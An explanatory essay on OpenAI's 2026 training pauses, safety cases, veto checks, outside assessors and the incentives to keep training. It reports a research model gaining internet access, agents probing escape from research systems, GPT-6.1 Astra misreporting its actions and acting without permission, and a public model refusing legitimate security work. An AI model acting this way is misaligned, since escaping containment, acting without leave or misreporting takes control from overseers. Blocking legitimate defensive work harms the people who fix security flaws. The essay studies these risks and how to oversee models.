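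OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after declaring it Critical. Willison (2026) quotes the company's plan to start with a limited set of organisations and offer the model to paying ChatGPT customers over the following days. The public version refuses much of the advanced security work that testers can do with the model. OpenAI concedes that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people who find and repair security flaws. This is a real drawback, because flaws stay open longer while defenders wait.

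OpenAI began the wider pause in September, 23 days after restarting its largest run. The pause came after another incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had spent August strengthening the systems meant to prevent this, so either the conditions for restarting were too weak or the company had not fully met them.

The September pause produced more visible results. OpenAI had teams of AI agents test whether they could escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. Like the dose limit on Shneiderman's pain pump, this protection doesn't depend on a model behaving well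 or a person noticing an alert.

The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, from a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed that training was still on hold. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. A developer could announce a restart as promptly as a pause and publish the evidence for it at the same time.

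GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. A person who approves an agent's actions depends on it to ask first and report accurately afterwards, so these faults would have weakened human control for every customer.

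The regression also limits what OpenAI can conclude from Astra's good results. The next version in the same line did worse within a month, so developers have to repeat the tests for each new model.

### What a safety case has to show

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal for deciding when training may continue. It calls for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run begins. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the same method for decisions about both developing and releasing AI, and noted its use in aviation and nuclear power.

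A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company", and breaks it into smaller, testable claims. OpenAI's guidelines cover three of these. Training should make the model unlikely to attempt anything unauthorised, the restricted environment should contain any attempt, and monitoring should detect it in time to stop it.

The argument depends on whether the three protections fail independently. Suppose a model attempts something unauthorised in one run in 10, the environment fails to contain one attempt in 20, and the monitors miss one escape in 10. If the failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run in 2,000. But a model capable enough to escape may also be harder to monitor. If the monitors miss half of the escapes, the figure rises to one in 400. A company that tests each protection separately could miss this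 dependence and underestimate the risk.

A model's safety also depends on how it is used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context". A good safety case for training a model without internet access would therefore provide little evidence that it is safe to give the model to a customer who connects it to email. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it went to customers.

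OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Sifakis raised a similar objection to certifying AI and concluded that organisations should keep AI out of the most critical uses, whereas OpenAI continues training while it works out how to make such a safety case.

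### Who would check the case

The guidelines include several checks, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes in detail:

- A colleague who did not write the safety case writes a dissent report that looks for gaps and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to answer it.
- A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
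- The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
- If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause all the runs affected.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically.

The automatic pause is a stop rule in the full sense, and it doesn't depend on anyone being willing to stop the run. The vetoes are also stronger than the US government's arrangement, in which an independent reviewer can only comment. But the executives with vetoes work for a company that loses money when a run stops. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power is not confined to one level of management. He wants OpenAI to count a blocked attempt as an incident, because an attempt is a warning even if the protections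 hold. He thinks the guidelines would be far better than present practice but not an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

OpenAI's executives appear to have set warnings aside. Months before the July attack, two employees told them that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could launch on time, according to a New York Times report in DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The report relies on messages the newspaper saw and on unnamed employees. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes safety concerns seriously but acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. Under the new guidelines, the training team would at least have had to answer the employees' objection in writing if it had appeared in a dissent report.

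Staff also have to feel safe enough to write one. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says they broke rules on sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers say they acted within their roles and warn that their dismissal will discourage others from speaking. Outsiders can't judge who is right without the results of the investigation. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees who are unsure what they may tell an outside reviewer will probably say less.

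David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and blamed the culture more than any missing rule. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wants developers to work more the way nuclear plants and busy airports do, with several overlapping safeguards that keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

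Outside assessors could be less exposed to that pressure. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will investigate whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether the safeguards would reveal it.

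Apollo's terms suggest that these assessments will be useful but not fully independent. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors will investigate and report, while OpenAI's executives keep the vetoes.

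### Voluntary conditions and competition

In its August statement, OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure in that passage. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company also describes its later halt to training as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

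An example with invented numbers shows why such sacrifices may be rare. If only one of two competing developers pauses for a month, it loses $1 billion in sales to the other. The pause also lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. An accident would cost the developer $20 billion, so the extra safety is worth only $400 million to it.

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---:|---:|
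| **The developer pauses** | gains $400 million | loses $600 million |
| **The developer continues** | gains $1 billion | gains nothing |

The developer earns $600 million more by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither pauses, although each would be $400 million better off if both did. An enforceable rule for both would solve this problem, but a joint promise would not, because each side would profit by breaking it.

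Liability could also persuade a developer to pause. If the accident would also cost outsiders $100 billion and the developer had to pay for that too, the safety gained by pausing would be worth $2.4 billion, and the developer would pause even if its rival didn't. US states have already gone to court against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its safeguards, and California has sued, listing 80 incidents that it describes as a loss of control. Neither case has established that a developer must pay for all the damage its models might cause.

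METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how early policies of this kind set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved insufficient. In February 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

A serious argument for such a change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful may end up with the most powerful model. But every developer can think of itself as the careful one. A company that pauses only if its rivals do also has an excuse to continue when competition is closest, which is when it has the most reason to cut corners.

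Competition didn't prevent every delay. OpenAI stopped work alone, and Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety incidents. But the OpenAI decisions are only modest evidence that voluntary conditions hold. Both pauses were short and followed incidents that had brought, or were likely to bring, public criticism. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been easy to give up, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its actions, and Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. A harder test would be a model that customers want and that fails only a safety requirement. Astra came closer to that test, but OpenAI concluded that it had passed.

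thezvi suggested that Anthropic return the favour. Its Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead after OpenAI's cancellation, so it could hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. He proposed that it do this without announcing a commitment, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on a slowdown. An unspoken arrangement of this kind would be fragile, since neither company could be sure why the other had delayed.

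Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September. Mediafax reports that the Trump administration and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg oppose this. According to the Associated Press, President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. That day, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for admitting the four assessors, so it may have had some effect. But a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, whereas federal agencies must stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards.

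OpenAI wants binding rules for its rivals as well as itself, and has asked Congress for a national framework that would apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would stop the more cautious companies from falling behind, but they do not say who would enforce those standards.

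A shared limit also needs a measure that works in every laboratory. OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Pachocki admits that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that they don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. A rival deciding whether to pause would have to trust OpenAI's account of how close OpenAI is to the limit.
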